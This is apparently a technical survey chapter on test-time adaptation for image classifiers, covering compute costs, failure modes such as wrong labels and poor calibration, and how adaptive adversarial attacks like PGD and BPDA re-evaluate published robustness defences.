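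Fitting only the final layer is much cheaper, since the neighbours' features are already in the store. With 50 neighbours, 512 features, 1,000 classes and 80 steps, training takes about

2 × 50 × 512 × 1,000 × 80 ≈ 4.1 billion multiplications

The CLIP network in those experiments uses about 4.4 billion multiplications to process one photograph, so adaptation roughly doubles the computation. With 600 neighbours and 50 steps, training takes as much computation as seven forward passes. Comparing the photograph with all 1.2 million stored examples adds only about 0.6 billion multiplications.

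Actual delays depend on more than arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues measured ResNet-50 on one graphics card:

| Procedure | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Adjusted normalisation only | 0.025 |
| Average over 4 copies | 0.063 |
| MEMO with 4 copies | 0.104 |
| Average over 64 copies | 0.774 |
| MEMO with 64 copies | 0.975 |

MEMO with 64 copies should take about three times as long as averaging predictions over the same copies, judging by the number of passes. It took only 26% longer because the program spent most of its time creating the copies one after another. Creating them faster would shorten both times, but the gradient step would then take up a larger share of MEMO's time. Four or eight copies already gave a significant part of the accuracy gain on ImageNet-R, so 64 is a poor default where speed matters.

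Published speeds can leave out the slowest stage. Oh and colleagues report 2,049 images per second for their memory-based method and 17 for DPE, a competing method that takes gradient steps. They computed all the image features beforehand and used no altered copies of the images. The figures are useful for comparing the adaptation stages, but a complete system would be much slower than 2,049 images per second because it also has to run CLIP.

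For large language models, searching the store is a noticeable part of the delay. Each search took Hardt and Sun 1.35 seconds, which would be too slow for many interactive services even without the training that follows. This delay matters less for work such as generating code overnight.

If many inputs share the same shift, keeping some state between them can take far less compute than adapting to each one separately. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running average of the features of all test images so far and subtracts it from each new image's features before the final layer. One batch of 64 images was enough to raise a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%, with one forward pass per image and no gradients. The method can't reset after every input, because the average over a single image equals that image's features, so subtracting it leaves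 zero and every image gets the same answer.

### Choosing between adaptation, voting and a larger model

A better static model is usually the first thing to try. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, prompt tuning raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small CLIP model from 58.2% to 60.7%, whereas static SigLIP reached 75.7%. The two models differ in training data and design as well as size, but a builder who chooses SigLIP gets the combined effect of all these differences. If the features have to stay the same, it may be possible to use a larger classifier on top of them. The widest one that Hübotter and colleagues trained on CLIP features needs about 6 million multiplications per image, almost 700 times fewer than fitting a final layer to 50 neighbours.

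A larger model has to be trained first, so the comparison also depends on the number of predictions. If training takes T seconds of computing time, and each prediction takes c_adapt seconds with adaptation and c_large with the larger model, the larger model is cheaper after

n = T / (c_adapt − c_large)

predictions. Suppose that training takes 100 hours on one graphics card and that the larger model needs 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 0.975 for MEMO. The larger model then becomes cheaper after about 390,000 images. A service that classifies a few hundred unusual images a month might never get there.

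If replacing the model is impossible or too expensive, the choice depends on the data available:

1. With ordinary inputs and a labelled store, compare a neighbour vote with a fitted final layer. The vote may be enough for a few well-separated classes, while the fitted layer is the better candidate for many similar ones.
2. With shifted inputs and no labels, start with averaging or voting over a few altered copies. Add a gradient step only if it improves accuracy more than spending the same time on additional copies.
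3. If many inputs come from the same changed conditions, consider batch adaptation, provided that the application can accept answers that depend on earlier inputs.

For the first case, an intermediate option is to do the training before prediction time. Hübotter and colleagues divided the handwritten digits into clusters, fitted a separate final layer around the centre of each, and classified every test image using the layer with the nearest centre. As the number of layers grew, accuracy approached that of per-input adaptation, with about as much computation as a static model. However, they tested the method only on digits and used up to 50,000 layers for 60,000 training images, so it may need too much memory for larger tasks.

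A system can also adapt only when the static model is unsure, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for future work. If it adapts to a fraction q of the inputs, the average time is

c_static + q × c_adapt

Running MEMO with 64 copies on only the 20% of images the static model is least confident about would take about 0.22 seconds per image, averaged over all images. Running it with 4 copies on every image takes 0.10 seconds per image, so reducing the number of copies can save more time than adapting selectively. Selective adaptation also leaves the static model's confident errors uncorrected.

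Whichever methods are compared, the test needs enough labelled inputs to detect a gain of about one point. Suppose that adaptation changes whether the answer is correct on 5% of inputs, correcting 3% and spoiling 2%. With n test inputs, the standard error of the one-point gain is about

√(0.05/n)

which is half a point for 2,000 inputs. The gain would then be only two standard errors above zero, so a test with a few hundred inputs could not distinguish it from chance.

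## How poor reference examples mislead the model

Adapting to bad reference examples can make a system less accurate than the static model, even when nobody is attacking it. Ordinary faults such as labelling errors, misleading neighbours and unsuitable alterations of a photograph matter more when the system learns from only a few examples.

### One wrong label

In the example with three labelled neighbours, one gradient step raised the probability of class 1 from 0.45 to 0.57, which changed the prediction from class 0 to class 1. Suppose an annotator had mistakenly labelled the nearest neighbour, (1.1, 1.2), as class 0. Its error p − y is then 0.475 instead of −0.525, and its gradient is (0.523, 0.570). The mean gradient becomes (0.128, 0.197), and a step of size 1 gives w′ = (0.872, −1.197). The test input now scores −0.565, so the probability of class 1 falls from 0.45 to 0.36, and the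 model becomes more confident in its original prediction of class 0.

For a single step, changing a neighbour's label from 1 to 0 lowers the test input's score by

(η/k) xᵢ·x

regardless of what the model predicted for that neighbour. Here the drop is 2.54/3 = 0.85. Errors do the most damage on the neighbours most similar to the test input.

Random errors partly cancel out in a larger neighbourhood. If each label is wrong with probability e, and s is a typical dot product between a neighbour and the test input, the errors scatter the score by about

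η s √(e(1 − e)/k)

With s = 2.4, a step size of 1 and 10% wrong labels, that is 0.42 for three neighbours and 0.10 for 50. The correct labels moved the score by 0.48. Using more neighbours doesn't help if annotators regularly confuse two species, because the same mistake then occurs throughout the neighbourhood.

Discarding neighbours whose labels differ from the static model's predictions would do harm in this example. The static model gives (1.1, 1.2) a probability of 0.475 for class 1, so its prediction matches the wrong label, and the filter would accept that label and reject the right one. Such a filter tends to remove the examples that could correct the model.

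Weighting neighbours by closeness doesn't help when the closest one has the wrong label. Without weighting, the error lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.57 to 0.36. With weights proportional to 1/distance, the error lowers it from 0.58 to 0.31.

With 512 features and 50 neighbours, a final layer can usually fit any set of labels, so a low loss on the neighbours after training is no evidence that their labels are right. A better check is to leave out one neighbour, adapt the model to the others and see whether it predicts the omitted neighbour's label. This check needs more than three neighbours. With only three, a model adapted without (1.1, 1.2) gives that point a probability of 0.49 for class 1, which supports neither label.

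When a system guesses the labels of its stored examples, wrong guesses can reduce its accuracy. Jang, Chung and Chung (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*, compared several such systems on four collections in which the test images differ in style or source from the training images. Training a network on its own confident predictions reduced average accuracy from 64.2% to 57.4%. Their own method, which reached 66.4%, stores earlier test inputs, drops those with uncertain predictions, and trains small added layers to predict the mix of labels among each input's neighbours. Averaging the neighbours' labels helps when the errors are scattered, but on the hardest collection, where the static model was right only 40.6% of the time, the method added two percentage points.

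### Correct labels that still mislead

A neighbour can resemble the test input but belong to a different class. Such neighbours are useful if the features distinguish the classes, because they show where the boundary lies. If the features of wolves and huskies are practically identical, however, training on the neighbours can only push the prediction towards the proportion of each label among them. With 40 huskies and 10 wolves, the predicted probability of husky approaches 80% for either animal. The prediction reflects how many photographs of each class the store contains. Retrieving equal numbers from each class removes that bias, but telling the animals apart requires better features.

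The correct class may also be absent from the neighbours. If 5% of the examples near the test input belong to it and the search works like random sampling, a set of 10 neighbours contains no example of it 60% of the time, and a set of 50 contains none 8% of the time. The update formula for a final layer implies that training on the neighbours then lowers the missing class's score. For example, if the model gives that class a probability of 0.3 on every neighbour and each neighbour has a similarity of 0.8 to the test input, one step of size 1 lowers the class's score by 0.24, and further steps lower it more.

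This failure is easy to spot when the neighbours include no example of the static model's first choice. The system can then also retrieve a few examples of the static model's top classes. This prevents the search from eliminating a class the model ranked highly, but it can't recover a class that both the model and the search missed.

### Searching with distorted features

Distribution shift can make the search return the wrong examples. Suppose a clear photograph of a wolf has features (0, 0), the nearest stored wolf is at (−1, 0), and the nearest husky is at (1.5, 0). If fog moves the photograph's features by (0.5, 0), the wolf is 1.5 away and the husky only 1.0. The system then adapts to huskies, even though the stored examples are labelled correctly. An attacker could deliberately move the features in the same way.

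If the same network classifies the image and retrieves the reference examples, the distortion that causes a wrong prediction also makes the network retrieve examples that support it. A separate retrieval network can help, and the large advantage of DINOv2 features over CLIP features on ImageNet-A is evidence for this.

Another remedy is to fill the store with images from the new conditions. If fog shifts every image's features by the same amount, the distances between foggy images stay the same. Jang, Chung and Chung's system benefits from this because its stored examples are earlier test inputs. However, those examples have only predicted labels, and the system's answers depend on which inputs came earlier. A small set of labelled photographs taken in fog would avoid both problems.

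### Altered copies that no longer show the class

Random cropping can remove the object from a photograph. In the standard procedure for prompt tuning, each crop covers between 8% and 100% of the image, with every area equally likely, so about 12 of the 63 crops show less than a quarter of the image. The model can still make a confident prediction for a small crop that contains only background, and selection by entropy may then keep that crop over one that shows the object. A confident prediction can also be right for the crop but wrong for the photograph, as when a crop from a picture of a dog beside a bicycle shows only the bicycle.

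Preferring typical copies doesn't solve this problem. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested two scores for how typical a copy is, using images where the averaged prediction was wrong but the prediction for at least one copy was right. The first score measured how close a copy's features were to those of the other copies, and the second measured how close they were to those of the original image. When a correctly classified copy was paired with a misclassified one, the scores ranked the correct copy higher only 45% and 47% of the time, respectively, slightly worse than chance.

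Other alterations change the class. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a colour change can make an unripe fruit look ripe. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) leaves out CutOut, which blanks part of an image, because it clearly doesn't preserve the label in many domains.

It can be hard to guess which classes an alteration will harm. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared training on random crops with training on a fixed central crop. Random cropping lowered accuracy on about 12% of classes, with a loss of 22 percentage points on cassette players. The names of the harmed classes showed no pattern. These results concern training, but they are a good reason to check each class separately before using crops at prediction time.

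Even mild alterations to an image can make predictions worse. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested flips, slight rotations and modest colour changes on three medical image benchmarks with four network designs. Averaging predictions over the altered copies consistently lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the copies and the statistics in the networks' batch normalisation layers. These tests did not change the networks' weights, but a gradient step on the same copies would train the model on the same faulty predictions.

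Overall accuracy can hide these failures. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) found that averaging improved overall accuracy for every network it tested, but also made many correct predictions wrong. A builder should therefore count corrected predictions and new errors separately on labelled images, and drop alterations that cause many new errors.

### Confidence that rises faster than accuracy

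Lowering entropy makes a prediction more confident whether it is right or wrong. The expected calibration error, introduced earlier, measures the damage. With m predictions sorted by confidence into groups B_k, it equals

Σ (|B_k|/m) |accuracy(B_k) − average confidence(B_k)|

If a model gives every answer with 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the error is 20 percentage points.

*C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) measured how prompt tuning affects accuracy and calibration error on eleven datasets. With a common version of CLIP, tuning raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0%, but it also raised calibration error from 4.43 to 11.6 points. On satellite images, accuracy rose by about one point, while calibration error rose from 7.4 to 21.5 points.

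They also compared 80 fixed wordings of the class phrases and found that wordings with similar accuracy could differ greatly in calibration. The text features of the classes were further apart with the better-calibrated wordings. C-TPT therefore adds a term to the adaptation loss to increase the average distance between the class features and their centre. This reduced the calibration error to 5.13 points and left accuracy at 64.8%.

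*O-TPT* (Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues, 2025) instead pushes the class features towards right angles with one another. Later methods change the starting prompt or the loss itself. The table gives averages over ten specialised datasets with the same version of CLIP.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Static CLIP | 63.41 | 4.67 |
| Prompt tuning | 64.62 | 11.67 |
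| C-TPT | 64.48 | 5.32 |
| O-TPT | 64.12 | 4.46 |
| FPP | 65.37 | 4.13 |
| KL objective | 65.71 | 3.65 |

FPP comes from Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*. They point out that the extra terms in C-TPT and O-TPT depend only on the class names and the prompt. Since the prompt resets before every image, those terms have the same gradient each time. With one plain gradient step, they amount to moving the starting prompt by a fixed amount, so they don't respond to the image at all. (The AdamW optimiser doesn't simply add the two gradients, so in practice this is an approximation.)

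FPP therefore chooses a better starting prompt in advance. It looks for one that gives nearly the same class features as "a photo of a" and whose features change little under small random disturbances. This search needs no images and adds no computation at prediction time. FPP's higher accuracy comes almost entirely from the satellite image dataset. Without that dataset, FPP averages 67.0% and ordinary prompt tuning 67.1%, so the main benefit is calibration.

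The KL objective addresses a mismatch in the original method, which sharpens the average prediction for the copies but takes its answer from the original image. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, minimise

Σ p_aug(c) log(p_aug(c)/p(c)), summed over the classes c

where p is the prediction for the original image and p_aug the average over the copies. Suppose that p is (0.9, 0.1) and p_aug is (0.6, 0.4). The entropy loss pushes the average further towards class 1. The new loss pulls the original prediction down towards 0.6, because the copies are less certain.

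Before averaging, Choi and colleagues also sharpen the predictions of copies with more than about 91% confidence and soften the rest. A confidently wrong copy still gets extra influence, although averaging limits it. The method was better calibrated than static CLIP on eight of the ten datasets, but on satellite images its calibration error was 9.56 points, compared with 7.40 for static CLIP.

Rescaling the scores after tuning is simpler. Dividing scores of 2 and 0 by a temperature of 2 reduces the winner's probability from 0.88 to 0.73 without changing the prediction. Choosing the temperature normally requires labelled data. Yoon and colleagues fitted one on labelled ImageNet images and applied it to other datasets, which helped, though less than C-TPT on average. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) needs no labels because it uses static CLIP's predictions as a guide instead. This can remove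 some of the overconfidence that tuning adds, but it works poorly where static CLIP is itself badly calibrated.

How well a correction works also depends on the starting prompt. *A-TPT* (2025), which spreads the class features by angle, reports that with prompts already trained on labelled images, calibration error was 18.36 points with ordinary tuning, 10.4 with C-TPT, 7.91 with O-TPT and 3.63 with A-TPT. *SoC* (2026) tried 18 prompt wordings on two datasets and found that O-TPT became extremely overconfident with some wordings. A builder therefore has to measure calibration with the prompt that the system will use.

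### Inputs from unknown classes

A classifier of dogs and cats has no correct answer for a photograph of a fox. The photograph's labelled neighbours will all be dogs or cats, so training on them makes the classifier more confident in one of the two wrong answers. An entropy loss has the same effect.

*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) measured this in batch adaptation. Li and Shelhamer mixed corrupted CIFAR-10 images with equal numbers of corrupted house-number photographs, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Tent, which lowers entropy by adjusting normalisation layers, raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images from 81.7% to 85.3%. But the chance that a CIFAR-10 image received more confidence than a house-number photograph fell from 77.9% to 70.0%.

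Filtering out uncertain inputs only partly helps. In *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) show that the entropies of known and unknown images overlap heavily. They instead separate the images by how similar each one's features are to the nearest class centre. They set the cut-off by dividing a batch into two clusters. This is impossible with one input, so a per-input system would have to fix the cut-off in advance.

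UniEnt lowers entropy for inputs that seem known and raises it for inputs that seem unknown. In Li and Shelhamer's test, it increased the result from 70.0% to 87.2%. However, it rejected 89.5% of unknown images but accepted and correctly classified only 65.2% of known ones, at the cut-off where the average of these two rates was highest.

A system that resets can instead use the static model's confidence to decide whether to reject an input, and adapt only if it accepts the input. Adaptation then can't make rejection better or worse than the static model's.

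### Statistics estimated from one image

Adjusting normalisation statistics to a single photograph mixes up the conditions with the content. A dark image may come from a faulty camera or simply show a black cat. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analyse a simple case of this problem. Two equally common classes have values centred on −μ and μ, with standard deviation σ, and the static model separates them at zero. A shift then moves all the values by δ. The adapted model moves its boundary to the mean of n unlabelled inputs. For large n, this helps only if the shift is larger than about

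√(μ² + σ²) / √n

With μ = 2 and σ = 1, using a sample of 100 inputs to correct a shift is justified only if the shift is above roughly 0.22. For a single input, the paper's exact formula puts this threshold at about 2.0, where the static model already misclassifies a quarter of new inputs. Without any shift, the static model misclassifies 2.3% of inputs, and moving the boundary to one random input raises that to 25%.

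Mixing in the training statistics reduces this risk, but the best mixture varies. In *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt*, Dong, Konz and colleagues (2024) adapted networks that outline structures in medical images, using one image at a time. They ran each network with the training statistics, the image's own statistics and four mixtures of the two, then averaged the six predictions, giving more weight to those with lower entropy. The average overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 64.0 without adaptation to 71.6. The best competing methods reached 68.7, and MEMO reached 65.5.

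Picking only the lowest-entropy prediction was less stable than averaging. The method did best on two of the three datasets and came within 0.3 points of the best on the third. However, an outline involves thousands of pixel predictions, so entropy may be less reliable for a classifier that makes only one prediction per image.

### Choosing the step size without labels

A poor step size or stopping point can make a useful method harmful. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods and found that choosing their settings was very difficult, partly because each update affects how the model handles later batches. A bad choice could lower accuracy by tens of percentage points.

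Resetting removes the dependence on earlier inputs and prevents the collapse described for MEMO, in which the model gives every image the same label. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) ran Tent and MEMO on one noisy CIFAR-10 image at a time without resetting, and found that the collapse started when the model trained on some early images with very high loss. Earlier methods skip such images, while REALM gradually reduces their influence. A system that resets and skips uncertain inputs does not adapt to the ones the static model is most likely to get wrong.

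Even with a reset, the adaptation loss cannot be used to choose the settings. More steps usually lower the entropy, so choosing by loss favours adapting too much. Jang, Jeon and colleagues also warn that additional prompt-tuning steps increase the risk of confident errors. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) examines ways to select settings when there are no labels from the new conditions to use for ordinary validation.

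A practical substitute for test labels is labelled data from other shifts. Li and Shelhamer chose their settings on four kinds of corruption and tested them on fifteen others. Their cut-offs for rejecting inputs were the same as those they would have chosen using the test labels. Artificial corruptions have much in common, so settings may transfer less well from blurred photographs to a new hospital's scanner.

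### Declining to adapt

Unlabelled inputs may not contain the information needed to decide whether adaptation will help. Jhawar and Wang construct two situations in which the inputs look exactly alike and only the labels differ. Adaptation reduces the error rate from 56% to 25% in one and raises it from 21% to 53% in the other. If both situations are equally likely, any rule based on the inputs alone makes the wrong choice at least half the time.

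The average input can also shift because positive cases have become more common, even though neither class looks any different. A rule that responds as if the classes themselves had shifted moves the boundary towards the positive cases. This increases the error, because the best boundary has moved towards the negative cases.

In experiments with batch methods, Jhawar and Wang compared selection rules with the best choice for each test condition. On DomainNet-126, a collection of photographs, drawings and other image styles, never adapting added 1.9 percentage points of error relative to that choice, while a published rule based on entropy added 4.9. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the same rule did slightly better than never adapting. A rule for declining to adapt therefore needs the same labelled testing as the adaptation method.

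Limiting the size of the update gives some protection against poor reference examples, and it doesn't require predicting whether adaptation will help. Suppose the system changes only a final layer without bias terms, and all features have length 1. Each gradient step can then change the difference between two classes' scores by at most twice the step size, whatever the reference examples and their labels. If the step sizes add up to 0.5, the difference changes by at most 1 in total. The reference examples can then overturn the static model's answer only if that model rated another class at least 37% as probable as its first choice. The same limit prevents correct reference examples from fixing the static model's most confident errors.

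## Testing adaptation against adversarial inputs

Adapting to each input has not proved a reliable defence against an attacker who perturbs that input. Several defences of this kind had high reported accuracy under attack, but lost most or all of their advantage when researchers tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacks described here change only the test input, not the original weights or the reference store.

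### Why adaptation looked promising

An attack on a static model usually follows the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + a · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ; θ), y)))

where y is the correct label and a is the step size. Each step moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the clip keeps the total change to each value within a limit ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

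The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels. It raises accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 94.3% on unperturbed images and 0% under attack. An adversarially trained network scored 83.2% on unperturbed images and 44.3% under attack.

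Adaptation seemed to offer protection without that loss. The attacker computes a perturbation for the weights θ, but the system then adapts its weights to θ′ before classifying the image.

This only helps if the attacker can't anticipate the adaptation. If the system resets and makes no random choices, an attacker with a copy of the weights and the store can compute its answer for any image. Adaptation has then replaced one static function with a more complicated one, and the attacker has to

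maximise ℓ(f(x + δ; T(θ, R(x + δ))), y) over perturbations δ no larger than ε

Because the perturbation appears twice, a damaging one is harder to find by gradient steps, but one may still exist. Measured robust accuracy is the share of images on which one particular attack failed. It is therefore an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack may succeed on more images.

### Runtime masking and cleansing

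Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, tried to build a defence from labelled neighbours. The obvious version retrieves the training images nearest to the test input and trains the network on those images and perturbed copies, but it failed. In their example, a perturbed photograph of a car had features so close to those of trucks that most of its 1,024 neighbours were trucks. The labels were all correct, but training on these images pushed the network further towards the attacker's answer.

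They therefore added adversarial examples to the store. Before deployment, they ran an attack on the training images and stored four perturbed copies of each, with the correct label. A perturbed image of a car may lie among the trucks in feature space, but it still has the label "car". When they repeated the search, the perturbed test photograph's neighbours came from many classes.

For each test input, the system then takes four steps:

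1. It retrieves the 1,024 nearest examples from the enlarged store, using the features of a deep layer.
2. It sets aside the nearest 20% and trains on the rest until the loss on the held-out examples stops falling.
3. It classifies the test input with the adapted weights.
4. It trains on random images from the ordinary training set, to undo the bias of a one-sided neighbourhood, and keeps the resulting weights for the next input.

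Because of the last step, the system never resets. Wu and colleagues wanted this because a deployed system keeps receiving new inputs, and theory suggests that robust learning needs much more data than ordinary learning. They expected that changing the weights would hide the current gradients from the attacker ("masking"), and that training on similar-looking images with different labels would make the network stop relying on the patterns in adversarial perturbations ("cleansing").

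The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of an ordinary network with each defence under a PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Unperturbed images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 6.7 |
| Average the network's outputs for the neighbours, ordinary store | 84.3 | 8.0 |
| Classify by nearest images, enlarged store | 81.8 | 48.6 |
| Runtime masking and cleansing | 89.3 | 87.5 |

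The defence took about one second per image on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 40 seconds on ImageNet.

The attack in this table targeted the original network, without accounting for the defence. Wu and colleagues also designed two attacks that accounted for it. One perturbed the image so that its neighbours would include as few examples of the correct class as possible, and the defence kept 75.4% accuracy. The other ran PGD against the weights that the system had carried over from the previous input, and accuracy fell to 14.9%.

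They considered the second attack unrealistic, because the attacker must know every earlier input and submit the perturbed image before anyone else submits theirs. With an extended version that also refreshed the stored adversarial examples, accuracy was between 41% and 52% when the attacker's knowledge was 50 inputs out of date. Keeping recent inputs secret is therefore a real obstacle for an attacker, but a system that resets loses this protection because its starting weights are always θ.

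One of their own experiments suggests that much of the 87.5% depended on hiding the gradients. They switched off adaptation to the current input, kept the training from earlier inputs, and attacked the resulting weights directly with PGD. Accuracy was 26.2% after 5,000 inputs, so cleansing had some effect, but far less than the 87.5% implied.

### Attacking the models that adaptation will produce

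Chen and colleagues started from the fact that an attacker can also run the defence. Their simpler attack perturbs the image to fool the current model, runs the defence on the perturbed image to get a new adapted model, and repeats both steps against that model. After several rounds, it keeps the perturbation that worked best against the model adapted to it.

This can go round in circles. A perturbation that fools one adapted model leads the defence to produce another, which the same perturbation may not fool. Their stronger attack therefore aims at all the models from earlier rounds together. In round i it maximises

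(1/(i + 1)) Σ ℓ(f(x + δ; θⱼ), y), summed over the models θ₀ to θᵢ

A second version maximises the smallest of these losses instead of the average. Adversarial perturbations often transfer between similar models, so one that fools every model in the set has a good chance of fooling the next model the defence produces.

The test of runtime masking and cleansing used a sequence of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker didn't see the defender's random choices or intermediate weights. The first two rows use AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks on static models.

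| Test | Ordinary network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Static model, AutoAttack | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| Defence, AutoAttack on the static model | 94.2 | 77.9 |
| Defence, PGD on the static model | 97.6 | 71.7 |
| Defence, one adapted model at a time | 8.5 | 40.8 |
| Defence, average over a set of models | 8.0 | 42.5 |
| Defence, smallest loss over a set of models | 8.1 | 39.6 |

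The 97.6% accuracy on perturbed images should have raised suspicion by itself, because an attack should lower accuracy and the same system scored only 93.1% on unperturbed images. One possible reason is that PGD uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so perturbed images of one class may share a pattern that the network learns to recognise from the stored adversarial examples.

Attacking the set of models was hardly more effective against this defence, because attacking one adapted model at a time already reduced accuracy to 8.5%. It was much more effective against a batch method that trains a new network on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images together. That method's accuracy was 54.0% when the attack targeted one model at a time and 5.5% when it targeted the set.

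The results in the right-hand column are more discouraging for combining adaptation with adversarial training. The defence raised the network's accuracy on unperturbed images from 83.2% to 90.9%, but lowered its accuracy under the best attack from 44.3% to 39.6%.

The experiment doesn't settle the argument about secrecy, because the attacker perturbed every image in the sequence and so knew every input the system had received. An attacker on a public service with many users would not know this.

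DENT, another defence that Chen and colleagues tested, is closer to per-input adaptation because it returns to the original weights each time. It adjusts the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers to lower entropy. With one adversarially trained network, accuracy was 57.3% without DENT and apparently 80.1% with it when AutoAttack ran directly on the adapting system. Accuracy with DENT fell to 61.7% on perturbations made for the static network, and to 58.4% under a PGD attack designed to produce confident errors. Across seven networks, DENT's effect on accuracy under the best attack ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4.

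### A positive result for batches

Chen and colleagues found one approach that improved robustness. After receiving a batch of test images, the defender adversarially trains a new network from scratch with fresh random choices. The attacker can train similar networks but can't know which one the defender will get. To test this defense, the researchers perturbed images to fool ten such networks together, then tried those images on an eleventh. On CIFAR-10, it classified 54.1% correctly under their best attack, compared with 45.3% for a static adversarially trained network. On handwritten digits, the figures were 94.3% and 86.6%.

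*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a similar gain, from 41.1% to 53.5% on CIFAR-10. Its method combines adversarial training with a technique for adapting to unlabelled test data. The paper also proves that, for some problems, learning from the test inputs gives some robustness while a static model can have none.

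The gain from the first of these methods seems to come more from the unpredictable choice of network than from what the network learns from the test images. Training a network from scratch for every batch is also far too slow for most services, and doing so for every image would be even less practical. Still, the method suggests that adaptation might work if the attacker can't reproduce its outcome closely enough.

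### Nine defences, tested again

The largest re-examination is by Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They distinguish two kinds of defence. Input purification searches for a small change to the image that might undo the attack, then gives the new image to a static classifier. The other kind changes the classifier's weights, normalisation statistics or internal activations.

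The table gives accuracy in percent on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The limit is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. The last column compares prediction time with that of the static model.

| Defence | What it changes | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Model: features flow towards stable points | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Model: offsets added to activations | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
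| Hedge Defense | Input: raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Input: raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Label consistency | Input: makes predictions on augmentations agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Input: makes a second network rate it as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| AID-purifier | Input: same aim, using the classifier's activations | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
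| Contrastive reversal | Input: lowers a contrastive loss | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Score-based purification | Input: adds noise, then removes it | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the original test. The original paper reported 50%.

Five of the defences started from an adversarially trained network. None of them improved its accuracy under attack, and four lowered it by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, which gives a single accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 1.6 points. The smaller losses may therefore be due to chance, but nothing in the re-tests supports the claimed gains.

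The other four methods improved on networks with little or no robustness. Score-based purification did best, with 33.7%, but it makes prediction take 176 times as long, and ordinary adversarial training gives better protection without that slowdown.

Seven of the nine defences change the input, and the other two leave the network's own weights unchanged, so the direct evidence on methods that update weights comes from the work on runtime masking and cleansing and on DENT. The nine re-tests are still useful for evaluating such methods, because the flaws in the original tests can occur in tests of any defence with an optimisation step.

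### How a weak test flatters a defence

Gradient attacks need a usable gradient, and a defence can remove it without making the classifier more robust. Anti-adversary, for example, changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it already gives. Apart from rare numerical errors, this can't change the answer, but it can remove the gradient. If the winning class ends up with a score 20 higher than its only rival, the rival's probability is about two in a billion, which 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. The error p − y is then also zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, and the defended and undefended networks both scored 66.6%.

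Retrieval hides gradients in another way, because the set of neighbours changes in jumps. For example, the two-weight classifier with weights (1, −1) might receive the test input (1, 1.2) and take one step of size 1 on its nearest neighbour, (1.1, 1.2), which belongs to class 1. The adapted model then gives class 1 a probability of 0.76. If class 1 is correct and an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.05, the most damaging change with the neighbour held fixed moves the input to (0.95, 1.25) and lowers the probability only to 0.74.

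But the input (0.95, 1.25) is only 0.07 from the class-0 example (0.9, 1.3), compared with 0.16 from the old neighbour. When the search runs again, the system trains on the class-0 example instead, and the probability of class 1 falls to 0.21. A tester who computes gradients through the classifier but treats retrieval as fixed would miss nearly all of the danger. The attack on neighbours by Wu and colleagues addresses this by also computing gradients through the search.

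When part of a defence has no useful gradient, the usual workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces that part with a simple function when computing the gradient. The simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged. Closed-loop control's inventors had argued that adaptive attacks on it were infeasible, but an attack using an approximate gradient reduced its accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a better optimiser then lowered it to 5.6%.

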